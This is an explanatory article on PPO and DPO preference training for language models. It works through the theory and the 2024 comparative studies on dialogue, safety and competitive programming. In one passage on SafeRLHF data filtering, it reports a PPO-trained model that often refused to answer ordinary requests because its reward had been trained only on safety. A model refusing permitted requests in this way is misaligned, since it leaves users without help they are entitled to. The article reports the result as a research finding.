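# PPO and DPO for Language Model Alignment: The Comparative Studies of 2024

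## How PPO and DPO learn from preferences, and how the two main studies compared them

Preference training comes late in a chat model's training, when the model can already answer questions. The developer collects judgements from people or another model about which of two answers is better, and uses them to make the preferred kind of answer more likely. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) and direct preference optimization (DPO) are two widely used methods. PPO uses a separate model that learns to predict the judgements and score answers, and trains the language model by reinforcement learning to get higher scores. DPO trains the language model directly on the judgements.

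*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) compared the two methods on dialogue, safety and competitive programming. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used a wider range of chat, reasoning and coding benchmarks. PPO usually scored higher in both studies, which is slightly odd because in theory the two methods solve the same problem and have the same solution.

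### From a preference pair to a reward model

Before preference training, developers usually run supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example responses. The resulting model is the starting point for the policy, which is the reinforcement learning term for the system being trained. Here the policy is a language model, which defines a probability distribution over responses to a prompt.

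In a toy example, the prompt is "What is the capital of Australia?", and the SFT model has only three possible responses: Canberra with probability 0.5, Sydney with 0.3 and Melbourne with 0.2. An annotator sees the first two and picks Canberra. The prompt $x$, the chosen response $y_w$ (Canberra) and the rejected response $y_l$ (Sydney) make up one preference pair.

The pick gives an order but no distance. To get a distance, both methods borrow a statistical model that R. A. Bradley and M. E. Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every response has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of one response beating another depends on the gap between their scores:

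$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)} + e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If Canberra scores 1 and Sydney scores 0, about 73 annotators in 100 should pick Canberra. Scores of 101 and 100 would give the same prediction, because only the difference between the scores matters, and DPO depends on this.

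A reward model is a network that learns these scores. It is often a copy of the SFT model with an extra layer that outputs a single number, and its training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

over the preference pairs. With natural logarithms, one pair costs 0.69 when the two scores tie, 0.31 when the chosen response leads by 1, and 1.31 when it trails by 1.

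### The objective

Simply maximising the reward would be a mistake. The reward model is only accurate for responses like those it has seen, and a policy that chases its score can drift away from them or collapse onto one high-scoring answer. So the standard objective subtracts a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the SFT model:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

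The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over the policy's own responses, of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. The number $\beta$ sets its price.

In the toy case, suppose $\beta = 1$ and the reward is 1 for Canberra and 0 for Sydney and Melbourne. The unchanged SFT model gets an average reward of 0.5 with no penalty. Always answering Canberra gets the full reward of 1, but the penalty is $\log(1/0.5) = 0.69$, which leaves 0.31. The best policy lies between these two, giving Canberra a probability of 0.73, Sydney 0.16 and Melbourne 0.11, and it scores 0.62 after the penalty. At $\beta = 0.1$, a common setting in practice, the penalty is weaker and the best policy answers Canberra more than 99.9% of the time.

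### One step of PPO

PPO is older than chatbots. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, developed it at OpenAI and tried it on simulated robots and Atari games. In the language version each token (a word or piece of a word) is an action, and a whole response is one episode. A step goes like this:

1. The current policy generates a response to a prompt. No annotator has judged this response, and it need not appear in any preference pair.
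2. The reward model scores the finished response, and the score counts as a reward on the last token.
3. Each token pays its share of the KL penalty. A token with probability 0.4 under the policy and 0.2 under the reference model costs $\beta \log 2$, or about 0.07 at $\beta = 0.1$.
4. A further network, the value model, predicts at every token how much reward is still to come. The advantage $A_t$ of a token is the reward that did come, minus that prediction.
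5. An update makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative advantage less likely, within a limit.

(For step 4 both studies use a smoothed estimate with a parameter $\lambda$. Xu and colleagues set it to 1, which gives back the plain difference. Ivison and colleagues set it to 0.95.)

The limit in step 5 is PPO's own contribution. Write $\rho_t$ for the token's probability under the policy being updated, divided by its probability under the old policy that generated the batch. PPO maximises

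$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A_t\big)\big]$$

In the toy case, the value model should predict 0.5 at the start, so a sampled "Canberra" has an advantage of 0.5. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, raising its probability improves the objective only up to 0.6, where the ratio reaches 1.2. Past that point the objective is flat, and raising the probability further requires a new batch of responses. The minimum makes the clipping one-sided. If another update has mistakenly lowered Canberra's probability, the unclipped term applies and the gradient raises it again. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) describes clipping as an approximate limit on the size of each policy change that avoids the heavy computation earlier methods needed. In the original experiments on seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so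 that a random policy gets 0 and the best run gets 1, Schulman and colleagues measured 0.82 with clipping at 0.2 and −0.39 with no clipping or penalty.

In standard PPO, the denominator of the ratio is the old policy, which changes after every batch. The reference model normally stays fixed for the whole run and enters only through the KL penalty. The two are easy to confuse, and Ivison and colleagues write the ratio with the reference model in the denominator in their appendix.

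As Canberra becomes more likely, its penalty grows, which eventually stops the training. At probabilities of 0.73, 0.16 and 0.11, Canberra's net reward is $1 - 0.38 = 0.62$. Sydney and Melbourne earn no reward, but they are now less likely than under the reference model, so their penalty is negative and their net reward is also 0.62. Since all three responses now equal the average, every advantage is zero.

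### How DPO gets there without the reward model

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the same objective and noticed that its known solution could run backwards. Define

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

so that $\pi^*$ is the reference model with each response reweighted by its reward, and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. A little algebra then turns the objective into

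$$\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*\big)$$

The first term does not depend on the policy. The second is never positive and is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the optimum.

This formula is useless for computing the optimum directly, because $Z(x)$ sums over every possible response. But taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

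The awkward term depends on the prompt alone. Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the term cancels. Now put the policy under training, $\pi_\theta$, in place of $\pi^*$, and write $s_\theta(y)$ for $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, the scaled log-ratio of the probabilities that the two models give to response $y$. The reward-model loss becomes a loss on the policy:

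$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(s_\theta(y_w) - s_\theta(y_l)\big)\big]$$

The toy numbers confirm it. With $\beta = 1$, $Z = 0.5e + 0.3 + 0.2 = 1.86$.

| Response | Reference model | Reward | Optimal policy | Log-ratio to reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.5 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.38 |
| Sydney | 0.3 | 0 | 0.16 | −0.62 |
| Melbourne | 0.2 | 0 | 0.11 | −0.62 |

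Canberra's log-ratio exceeds Sydney's by exactly 1, the difference between their rewards. Anyone with both models could therefore calculate the rewards, up to a constant, without the reward model. This is why the DPO paper is subtitled "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model".

In each DPO step, the trainer computes the probabilities of both responses under the reference model and the policy, evaluates the loss, and updates the policy. The update raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, and is strongest for pairs that the policy currently ranks the wrong way round. The weight on each pair is $\sigma$ applied to the rejected response's scaled log-ratio minus the chosen one's. This weight is 0.5 at the start of training, when the policy and the reference model coincide, and 0.27 at the optimum in the table. When Rafailov and colleagues left the weight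 out, the model could degenerate.

DPO is an offline method because it trains on a fixed set of responses, often written by other models, and generates none of its own. PPO is online because the current policy writes the responses it then learns from. If the policy starts answering "Melbourne", PPO will sample that answer and the reward model will score it, even if the reward model is inaccurate on the subject. DPO training on the Canberra–Sydney pair would go on comparing Canberra with Sydney. Iterative DPO falls between the two, repeating DPO in rounds with new responses and new labels for each round.

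### What the shared optimum requires

The equivalence needs several things to be true at once. Annotators must choose as Bradley–Terry predicts. If they pick Canberra over Sydney 73 times in 100, the reward-model loss and the DPO loss both reach their minimum at a difference of 1. If they pick it every time, neither loss has a finite minimum, since a wider gap always lowers it a little further. There must also be enough comparisons to pin down the scores of all the responses that matter. The proof in the DPO paper assumes that the reference model gives every response some probability above zero. And both training runs must actually reach the optimum, with the same $\beta$ and the same reference model. (Later theory has made the conditions sharper.)

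If all of these assumptions hold, PPO and DPO end at the same policy. Any gap between them in an experiment must therefore come from the preference data, the optimisation, or the responses each method samples and trains on.

### Why the question was open in early 2024

The evidence available at the time was mixed. OpenAI (2022) reported training ChatGPT with SFT on conversations written by human trainers, then building a reward model from the trainers' rankings, then applying PPO. Xu and colleagues also classed Anthropic's Claude as a PPO model. Leading open models, however, used DPO. In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) trained a 7-billion-parameter (7B) chat model with DPO on GPT-4's ratings of other models' answers. Their runs typically took two to four hours on 16 GPUs. The model scored 7.34 on MT-Bench, a chat test that GPT-4 grades out of 10, against 6.86 for Meta's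 70B Llama 2 Chat, which was trained with reinforcement learning. The Tülu 2 family, from *Camels in a Changing Climate* (2023), also included DPO models. *Mixtral of Experts* (2024) reports that Mistral used SFT followed by DPO for Mixtral-Instruct, which had the highest MT-Bench score of any open-weights model in December 2023, at 8.30.

Comparing ChatGPT with Zephyr does not isolate the effect of the algorithm, because the two also differ in base model, data, annotators and budget. Any of these could account for a difference in quality.

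The DPO paper compared the two methods directly, and its results favoured DPO. On summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-4 preferred DPO's output to the human-written summary about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO. But the largest models tested had 6 billion parameters, and the dialogue test had no working PPO baseline. Rafailov and colleagues tried a publicly available PPO model but could not find a prompt or sampling temperature at which it beat the untuned base model, so they used the best of 128 sampled responses as a rough substitute. A reader could reasonably wonder whether PPO was worse or whether nobody outside the large companies had it running properly.

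### The two designs

| | Xu and colleagues | Ivison and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Policies | Llama 1 and 2 7B for dialogue and safety; Code Llama 7B, 13B and 34B for programming | Tülu 2 13B; a check on Llama 3 8B |
| Training data | Two preference datasets, two sets of programming problems | 14 preference datasets, five of them in the PPO–DPO comparison |
| Reward for PPO | Learned reward model; test cases for programming | Learned reward models of different sizes |
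| Form of DPO | Offline and iterative | Offline |
| Evaluation | Separate scoring models, GPT-4 as judge, hidden test cases | 11 benchmarks in six categories |

Xu and colleagues asked whether DPO was really better than PPO and whether PPO could do much better than its published results. Their design is distinctive for its programming tasks. Programs can be checked against test cases, so PPO can use a verifiable reward (10 for passing every test, 0 otherwise), and its results don't depend on the quality of a learned reward model. APPS, one of the two problem sets, has no preference pairs, so the group ran iterative DPO on it, sampling five programs per problem and using the tests to identify the correct ones. When all five failed, they used a correct solution from the dataset as the chosen response.

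Their PPO also included extras such as large batches and a reference model that slowly follows the policy. The moving reference model departs from the theory because it loosens the KL penalty as training goes on, so the optimum for this version of PPO is not quite the one that DPO's derivation assumes.

Ivison and colleagues changed one component at a time. They first ran DPO on all 14 datasets (UltraFeedback, a collection of GPT-4 ratings, counts twice, once for each way of combining the ratings). Then they trained a DPO model and a PPO model on each of five datasets, using the same SFT model and the same labelled pairs, and cut the larger datasets to 60,908 examples. Next, they kept PPO and varied the reward model and the prompts. The benchmarks cover factual knowledge, reasoning, coding, truthfulness, safety and instruction following, so they can show a method gaining in one area and losing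 in another. For the Llama 3 check, they repeated SFT, DPO and PPO on the newer base model without retuning.

The two groups also chose $\beta$ differently. Xu and colleagues used 0.1 as the default for both methods. Ivison and colleagues tuned each method separately in pilot runs and chose 0.05 for PPO, or 0.0325 with the largest reward model. For DPO they report 0.01 and credit the setting to the Zephyr recipe, although Tunstall and colleagues give 0.1 in the Zephyr paper. Separate tuning is a sensible way to find out which method a developer should use, but it is a weaker test of whether the two methods reach the same optimum, because changing $\beta$ changes the objective.

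## How the preference data affected each method

No preference dataset covers every response a model might give. In the Canberra example, the one preference pair contains no information about Melbourne. Xu and colleagues argued that such gaps are more dangerous for DPO than for PPO.

### Responses that nobody compared

Xu and colleagues argue in their Theorem 4.1 that, for a given preference dataset, the policies that can result from training a reward model and running PPO to the optimum are a proper subset of the policies that minimise the DPO loss. DPO can therefore reach every policy that PPO can, as well as some others.

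The log-ratios of an optimal PPO policy reproduce the reward model's score differences. So if the reward model has the lowest possible loss on the preference pairs, the policy has the lowest possible DPO loss, which makes it a DPO solution too. If PPO can exploit an error in the reward model, DPO can therefore end at the same bad policy, even though it doesn't use a reward model.

The word "proper" rests on a counterexample with three responses. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and the dataset is a single pair in which $y_1$ beats $y_2$. If the policy gives these two responses probabilities $a$ and $b$, the DPO loss is

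$$\log\big(1 + (b/a)^{\beta}\big)$$

which is lowest when $b = 0$, whatever the value of $a$. A policy with probabilities 0.1, 0 and 0.9 therefore minimises the loss, although nine times out of ten it gives a response that nobody has judged. PPO cannot end there. Its optimal policy multiplies each reference probability by a function of the reward, and zero stays zero. In their conference slides, Xu and colleagues added reward-model scores of 1, 0 and 10. Even with that absurd score for $y_3$, PPO puts all its probability on $y_1$.

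The problem with this example is that it gives $y_3$ a reference probability of zero. A language model's softmax function makes every token probability positive, so a response can be extremely unlikely but, rounding aside, never impossible. Suppose the reference probability of $y_3$ is one in a million instead, with the same scores and $\beta = 0.1$, which is an ordinary strength for the KL penalty. The mistaken reward advantage of 9 over $y_1$ then multiplies the odds of $y_3$ relative to $y_1$ by $e^{90}$, so the optimal PPO policy gives $y_3$ practically every time despite the penalty.

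The strict inclusion fails when all reference probabilities are positive. If a policy $\pi$ minimises the DPO loss with finite log-ratios, then the reward $r = \beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ minimises the reward-model loss, because the two losses are the same function of the score differences. For this reward, $e^{r/\beta} = \pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, so the normalising constant $Z$ is 1 and the KL-optimal policy is $\pi$ itself. PPO could therefore have reached $\pi$ too. *RLHF and IIA* (2023) contains a similar lemma: if the reward loss has a minimiser, DPO and the KL-penalised objective for that reward have identical optimal policies.

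The Canberra example works the same way. Suppose 73% of annotators prefer Canberra to Sydney, and $\beta = 1$. The policy in the earlier table, which gives Melbourne 0.11, minimizes the DPO loss. So does a policy that gives Melbourne 0.90, Canberra 0.082 and Sydney 0.018, because the loss depends only on the ratio of Canberra's probability to Sydney's. PPO ends at this second policy if the reward model scores Melbourne at 4.3, which the reward-model loss does not rule out.

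(All this assumes networks flexible enough to represent any policy and any reward. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) drops that assumption and constructs a case in which reinforcement learning on a learned reward does worse than DPO, and another in which it does better even when DPO gets freshly sampled pairs.)

The part of the theorem that still holds is a difference in training. Neither loss determines the value of the answer "Melbourne". But if that answer becomes common, PPO samples it and applies a KL penalty to each sample, while in DPO its probability can drift without a penalty.

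Xu and colleagues saw this drift in a small simulation with eight prompts and eight responses, where the preference data covered only some of the combinations. For one response missing from the data, DPO raised the probability from 0.11 under the reference model to 0.23. The learned reward model also overrated some missing responses, but PPO kept their probabilities low and found the right answers. A single toy simulation can show that the problem occurs, but it gives little evidence of how often.

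### How much the data must cover

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, made the argument quantitative with the concept of coverage. In their main analysis the responses in the dataset come from the reference model. Global coverage means that some constant $C$ satisfies

$$\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \le C$$

for every possible policy and every response, so even the strangest response must have a reasonable chance of appearing in the data. Partial coverage requires the same only of policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model.

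"The Importance of Online Data: Understanding Preference Fine-tuning via Coverage" proves that DPO needs preference data with global coverage, while partial coverage is enough for online reinforcement learning. If the learned reward has an average squared error of $\varepsilon$ on responses like those in the data, the policy's shortfall from the optimum is at most of order $C\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, where $C$ measures how poorly the data cover the responses a policy might produce. For DPO, $C$ is the worst case over all policies. Online reinforcement learning only needs the worst case over policies near the reference model, so its $C$ is never larger and can be much smaller.

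The second result also assumes that the learned reward never exceeds some limit $R'$ in absolute value. The optimal policy's KL divergence from the reference model is then at most $2R'/\beta$. This assumption is realistic for PPO, because implementations often clip or normalise rewards, but DPO's implied reward is a log-ratio, which has no natural limit.

Song and colleagues also criticised the earlier counterexample because it lets the reward be arbitrarily wrong and requires annotators who always agree, which under Bradley–Terry means an infinite reward gap. Their own proof avoids both problems and still shows that a policy can fit the data almost perfectly while its true objective is minus infinity. But like the earlier counterexample, it uses a third response with a reference probability of exactly zero. With a real language model, $C$ is finite, and the result becomes a comparison between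 two upper bounds.

Those bounds can be very loose. If the reference model gives some response a probability of $10^{-50}$, DPO's constant is at least $10^{50}$. PPO's guarantee may not be much use either. Xu and colleagues' experiments clipped rewards at 20 and used $\beta = 0.1$, which gives a KL limit of 400 and allows enormous probability ratios. So the theory gives a good reason to expect gaps in the data to hurt DPO more than PPO, but no useful estimate of how much more.

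A hybrid method in the same paper, HyPO, provided a more direct test. It keeps the DPO loss and adds a KL penalty measured on fresh responses from the policy, without a reward model or new labels. On Reddit summaries with a 2.8B model, its win rate as judged by GPT-4 was 50.5%, against 44.4% for DPO, and its KL divergence from the reference model was 49, against 69. With a 1.4B model, the win rate was 46.4% for HyPO and 42.2% for DPO. All these figures are averages over three runs. Since the penalty was the only addition, unchecked drift probably explains part of DPO's weakness, but it does not explain all of it, because HyPO still had a lower win rate than PPO.

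Gaps in the preference data are not always harmful. Song and colleagues simulated 100 responses described by 16 shared features, with preference pairs for only 50 of them and the best response among the other 50. Both DPO and online reinforcement learning made that unseen best response more likely. When the group treated 500 responses as unrelated, DPO raised the average probability of the unseen half, however bad those responses were. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, state a theorem that a DPO step leaves the probability of an unseen response unchanged. This seems inconsistent with both simulations, although they are right that no term in the DPO loss rewards a good response that is missing from the comparisons. Language models are more like the first simulation because they share parameters across responses, and DPO has to rely on generalisation from the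 responses it has seen to make good unseen ones more likely.

### Safety training with mismatched data

Xu and colleagues then tested the effect of data on a real model, using SafeRLHF, a dataset of more than 30,000 expert comparisons with separate judgements of which response is more helpful and which is safer. They combined the two judgements into one preference, choosing the more helpful response if both were safe and the safer one otherwise. The starting model was Llama 2 7B with SFT on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. They scored the results with the evaluation models released with SafeRLHF, which were not used in training. Helpfulness is measured relative to Beaver, the model released with the dataset, and a lower harmfulness score is better.

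| Training | Helpfulness | Harmfulness | Safe responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on Alpaca only | −2.62 | 1.50 | 41.6% |
| DPO from the Alpaca model | −4.19 | −0.97 | 55.4% |
| DPO after further SFT on safe responses | −1.62 | −3.50 | 71.8% |
| Same, without pairs of two unsafe responses | 2.46 | −4.88 | 80.8% |
| Same, also without pairs of two safe responses | −2.86 | −6.82 | 95.8% |
| Iterative DPO, fourth round | −2.96 | −11.07 | 99.9% |
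| PPO from the Alpaca model | 1.69 | −12.08 | 99.5% |
| PPO after further SFT on safe responses | 4.47 | −12.33 | 99.6% |

Xu and colleagues attribute DPO's poor initial results to distribution shift. The Alpaca model seldom writes anything resembling the SafeRLHF responses, so DPO can adjust the relative probabilities of those responses without much improving the model's own. Further SFT on the dataset's safe responses brought the model's outputs closer to the dataset and raised the safety rate by 16.4 percentage points. But it also taught the model safe answers directly, so the closer match can't be credited with the whole gain.

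Removing the pairs with two unsafe responses then improved both DPO's safety and its helpfulness. Its helpfulness score of 2.46 was higher than that of PPO from the Alpaca model, but almost a fifth of its responses were still unsafe. Also removing the pairs with two safe responses eliminated every comparison decided on helpfulness. Safety rose to 95.8%, but helpfulness fell by more than five points.

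Iterative DPO started from the model with the extra SFT. In each round, a learned reward model labeled fresh responses, and the latest policy became the reference model for the next round. The safety rate was 86.7% after one round and 99.7% after two. Helpfulness stayed between −3.27 and −2.96 over four rounds. Training on fresh responses closed the safety gap with PPO, but PPO remained far more helpful.

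The choice of reference model mattered in programming too. Code Llama 13B trained with DPO solved 0.24% of APPS problems within five attempts when training started from the plain model, and 12.8% when it started from a version with SFT on programming solutions. With PPO, the figures were 13.8% and 15.1%, respectively. This is the clearest evidence in the paper that DPO depends more heavily on the starting model than PPO does.

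A poor reference model can hold back either method, though. Suppose it gives Sydney a probability of 0.8 and Canberra 0.1 as the capital of Australia. If Canberra's reward is higher by 1 and $\beta = 1$, the KL-optimal policy still favours Sydney by about three to one. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* that DPO and reinforcement learning have different objectives in such cases. That seems too strong. If annotators' choices follow Bradley–Terry, with some of them picking Sydney, the DPO loss has its minimum at the same three-to-one ratio. They are still right to warn that a falling DPO loss shows only that the policy has moved towards the chosen response relative to the reference model, and that the policy may still prefer the rejected one.

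### PPO's own sensitivity

Filtering also affected PPO. Removing the pairs of two unsafe responses raised its helpfulness from 1.69 to 5.88 but lowered its safety rate from 99.5% to 92.6%. When Xu and colleagues also removed the pairs of two safe responses, helpfulness fell to −8.04, with 94.9% of responses safe. The resulting model often refused to answer. Their explanation is that the remaining pairs trained the reward model only on safety, and refusing is always safe.

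DPO's helpfulness on the doubly filtered data was −2.86, so PPO did considerably worse on this measure. The comparison is not quite fair, since the PPO runs started from the Alpaca model and the DPO runs from the one with extra SFT. Even so, helpfulness fell by almost 14 points for PPO and about 5 for DPO, which fits the idea that PPO is better at maximising whatever the reward model has learned to favour, even when that is one-sided.

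A test on HH-RLHF, a dataset of about 170,000 comparisons for training helpful and harmless assistants, also hurt both methods. The group replaced the full dataset with one of its helpfulness subsets and scored the models with a separate reward model:

| Training data | SFT | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full HH-RLHF | 0.532 | 0.615 | 0.718 |
| Helpfulness subset | – | 0.544 | 0.602 |

PPO lost more than DPO in absolute terms, but it kept more than a third of its improvement over the SFT model, while DPO kept about a seventh. The subset is smaller and narrower, so the test does not separate the effect of the amount of data from the effect of its coverage.

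### Fourteen datasets, one method

Ivison and colleagues trained 14 models with DPO, changing only the dataset. The SFT model averaged 56.8 across their six benchmark categories, and the DPO models averaged between 51.5 and 61.0.

| Dataset | Source of judgements | Pairs | Truthfulness | Safety | Instruction following | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | – | – | 56.6 | 91.8 | 44.2 | 56.8 |
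| UltraFeedback, per-aspect scores | GPT-4 | 60,908 | 69.3 | 91.9 | 52.8 | 61.0 |
| UltraFeedback, overall score | GPT-4 | 60,908 | 67.6 | 92.1 | 51.1 | 60.3 |
| Nectar | AI model | 180,099 | 68.2 | 93.1 | 47.8 | 59.2 |
| HH-RLHF | People | 158,530 | 65.6 | 93.1 | 45.4 | 58.1 |
| HelpSteer | People | 9,270 | 60.3 | 92.5 | 45.2 | 58.0 |
| StackExchange | Website votes | 500,000 | 67.4 | 92.6 | 44.6 | 57.8 |
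| Chatbot Arena 2023 | Website users | 20,465 | 58.5 | 67.3 | 50.8 | 54.7 |
| Chatbot Arena 2024 | Website users | 34,269 | 56.7 | 58.1 | 50.7 | 51.5 |

The other six runs averaged between 56.2 and 57.2, close to the SFT model. Dataset size was a poor guide to quality, since training on HelpSteer's 9,270 pairs worked as well as training on HH-RLHF's 158,530. The gains were mostly in truthfulness and instruction following, and no dataset changed the factual knowledge score by more than a point.

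The two UltraFeedback rows are easy to compare because they come from the same collection of responses. GPT-4 had rated each response on several aspects and also given it an overall score. Choosing the winner by the average of the aspect ratings gave 61.0, against 60.3 for the overall score. The improvement is small, but it required no new data.

The truthfulness gain did not come from training on the benchmark's prompts. Ivison and colleagues measured truthfulness with TruthfulQA, and although UltraFeedback originally included prompts from it, they trained on a version without them. In a separate run, they trained only on the 811 TruthfulQA prompts, and the model scored 55.7 on truthfulness, slightly below the SFT model.

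Chatbot Arena is a website where volunteers compare answers from two chatbots and vote for the better one. Training with DPO on the votes released in 2024 raised the instruction-following score by 6.5 points and lowered the safety score by 33.7. The drop in safety accounts for the whole drop in the average; with safety unchanged, the model would have averaged about 57.1. Ivison and colleagues suggest that the volunteers generally prefer more toxic answers. Votes against refusals could also lower the safety score, because one of the two safety benchmarks tests whether a model refuses unsafe requests.

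The choice of dataset affected PPO much as it affected DPO. On the five datasets where the group ran both methods, average scores ranged from 54.7 to 61.0 for DPO and from 55.9 to 62.2 for PPO, and the datasets ranked in the same order for both. Changing the dataset could therefore shift either method's average by up to 6.3 points, about nine times PPO's average advantage over DPO on the same data.

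A newer dataset, TuluDPO, has since outperformed UltraFeedback. In *When Data is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) ran DPO on five open datasets with identical training settings. Training Llama 3.1 8B on TuluDPO raised its average over 14 benchmarks from 50.1 to 54.0, while UltraFeedback raised it to 51.4. TuluDPO also gave the best results with Qwen 2.5 7B. The researchers then checked the preference labels with an independent reward model, which agreed with only 70–80% of them in four of the five datasets, including UltraFeedback and TuluDPO. Some of the disagreements must be the reward model's errors, but a set of pairs selected from all five datasets, partly by the reward model's scores, gave better results than TuluDPO on key benchmarks despite being 30% smaller.

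### Good labels or good responses

A dataset's quality could come from its labels or from its responses. To separate the two, Ivison and colleagues divided the models that wrote UltraFeedback's responses into three groups by their average GPT-4 rating. The top group included GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the bottom group included Alpaca 7B and Falcon 40B Instruct. For each group they built a dataset of 10,000 prompts, using the group's best-rated response to each prompt as the chosen response and a random lower-rated one as the rejected response.

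The strength of the models that wrote the responses made little difference. DPO averaged 57.3 with the strongest models, 58.1 with the middle group and 57.5 with the weakest. The source of the prompts had a larger effect, with averages from 56.7 to 58.9, though these sets also varied in size. Ivison and colleagues concluded that GPT-4's decisions about which response was better mattered more than the quality of the responses.

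Pan and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion. If the chosen and rejected responses are independent draws from distributions $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$, they show that the policy minimising the DPO loss is

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

With $\beta = 1$ and rejected responses drawn from the reference model, the policy DPO learns is $\pi_w$, the distribution of the chosen responses, so it writes like those responses and no better. In the experiments, raising the quality of the chosen responses while keeping the rejected ones the same consistently improved DPO. Changing the quality of the rejected responses, with the chosen ones fixed, made little difference.

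Differences in design may explain part of the conflict. Replacing weak models' responses with strong models' responses in UltraFeedback improves both the chosen and rejected responses, and may narrow the gap between them. Pan and colleagues varied the chosen and rejected responses separately, and also found that better chosen responses helped when the gap stayed constant. Their design is the better test of response quality. An effect would also have been hard to detect in the UltraFeedback test, because none of its three sets improved on the SFT model by more than 1.3 points, compared with 4.2 for the full dataset. The test does show that DPO can learn something from weak models' responses when a strong model labels them.

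## Head-to-head results, training costs and developers' choices

In the two main studies, PPO outperformed DPO by a small margin in chat and a large one in competitive programming, but it needed far more computing time.

### Dialogue and safety

Xu and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on HH-RLHF with PPO and with DPO, then used GPT-4 to compare the two models' answers to 100 test prompts. GPT-4 judged each pair once in each order, and inconsistent verdicts counted as ties. PPO won 42 comparisons, DPO won 30, and 28 were ties. Four human raters also judged each pair, and they favoured PPO by 45 to 29. PPO also beat iterative DPO, by 36 to 28 with GPT-4 as judge and by 38 to 33 with human raters.

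These margins are modest for a test of this size. If the two models were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 42 to 30 would occur about one time in five. GPT-4 and the human raters agreed on only about 60% of the comparisons. When GPT-4 compared each model with the dataset's chosen responses, PPO won 57 times and DPO 55.

The separate reward model used for scoring showed a clearer order, with iterative DPO, at 0.678, between DPO and PPO. Changing the KL penalty did not close the gap. DPO scored between 0.597 and 0.611 for $\beta$ from 0.05 to 0.2, while PPO scored 0.705 even with no penalty at all. (The group did not try DPO at 0.01, the value that Ivison and colleagues settled on.)

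Iterative DPO had a higher safety rate than PPO on SafeRLHF, so the claim in the study's abstract that PPO surpassed other alignment methods "in all cases" is too strong. The difference was marginal with Llama 2. With Llama 1, iterative DPO reached 100%, against 98.6% for PPO, and also had a better harmfulness score. PPO produced the more helpful model with both Llama versions.

### Competitive programming

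The largest differences were in code, where the reward came from test cases rather than a learned reward model. On APPS, Xu and colleagues measured pass@5, the share of problems a model solves with at least one of five programs.

| Code Llama size | Method | Introductory | Interview | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | SFT | 30.0% | 7.8% | 2.8% |
| 7B | Iterative DPO | 20.9% | 3.4% | 1.3% |
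| 7B | PPO | 29.4% | 7.6% | 2.4% |
| 13B | SFT | 33.7% | 8.7% | 3.6% |
| 13B | Iterative DPO | 33.0% | 8.0% | 2.8% |
| 13B | PPO | 36.4% | 11.5% | 4.6% |
| 34B | SFT | 38.6% | 10.1% | 3.9% |
| 34B | Iterative DPO | 34.2% | 9.3% | 3.7% |
| 34B | PPO | 44.4% | 18.0% | 9.1% |

PPO beat iterative DPO at every model size, but at 7B it was slightly worse than the SFT model it started from. PPO's benefit grew with model size.

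CodeContests is harder and is scored by 10@1k. The model writes 1,000 programs for each problem, and the evaluators run them on the public tests in the problem description and submit only ten to the hidden tests. PPO solved 22.4% of the test problems, the SFT model 15.2%, iterative DPO 3.2% and DPO none. After one pass through the data, the DPO model produced a lot of meaningless code. PPO also beat DeepMind's 41B AlphaCode, which had solved 16.4% of the test problems, although AlphaCode did better on the validation problems, with 21.0% to PPO's 19.7%.

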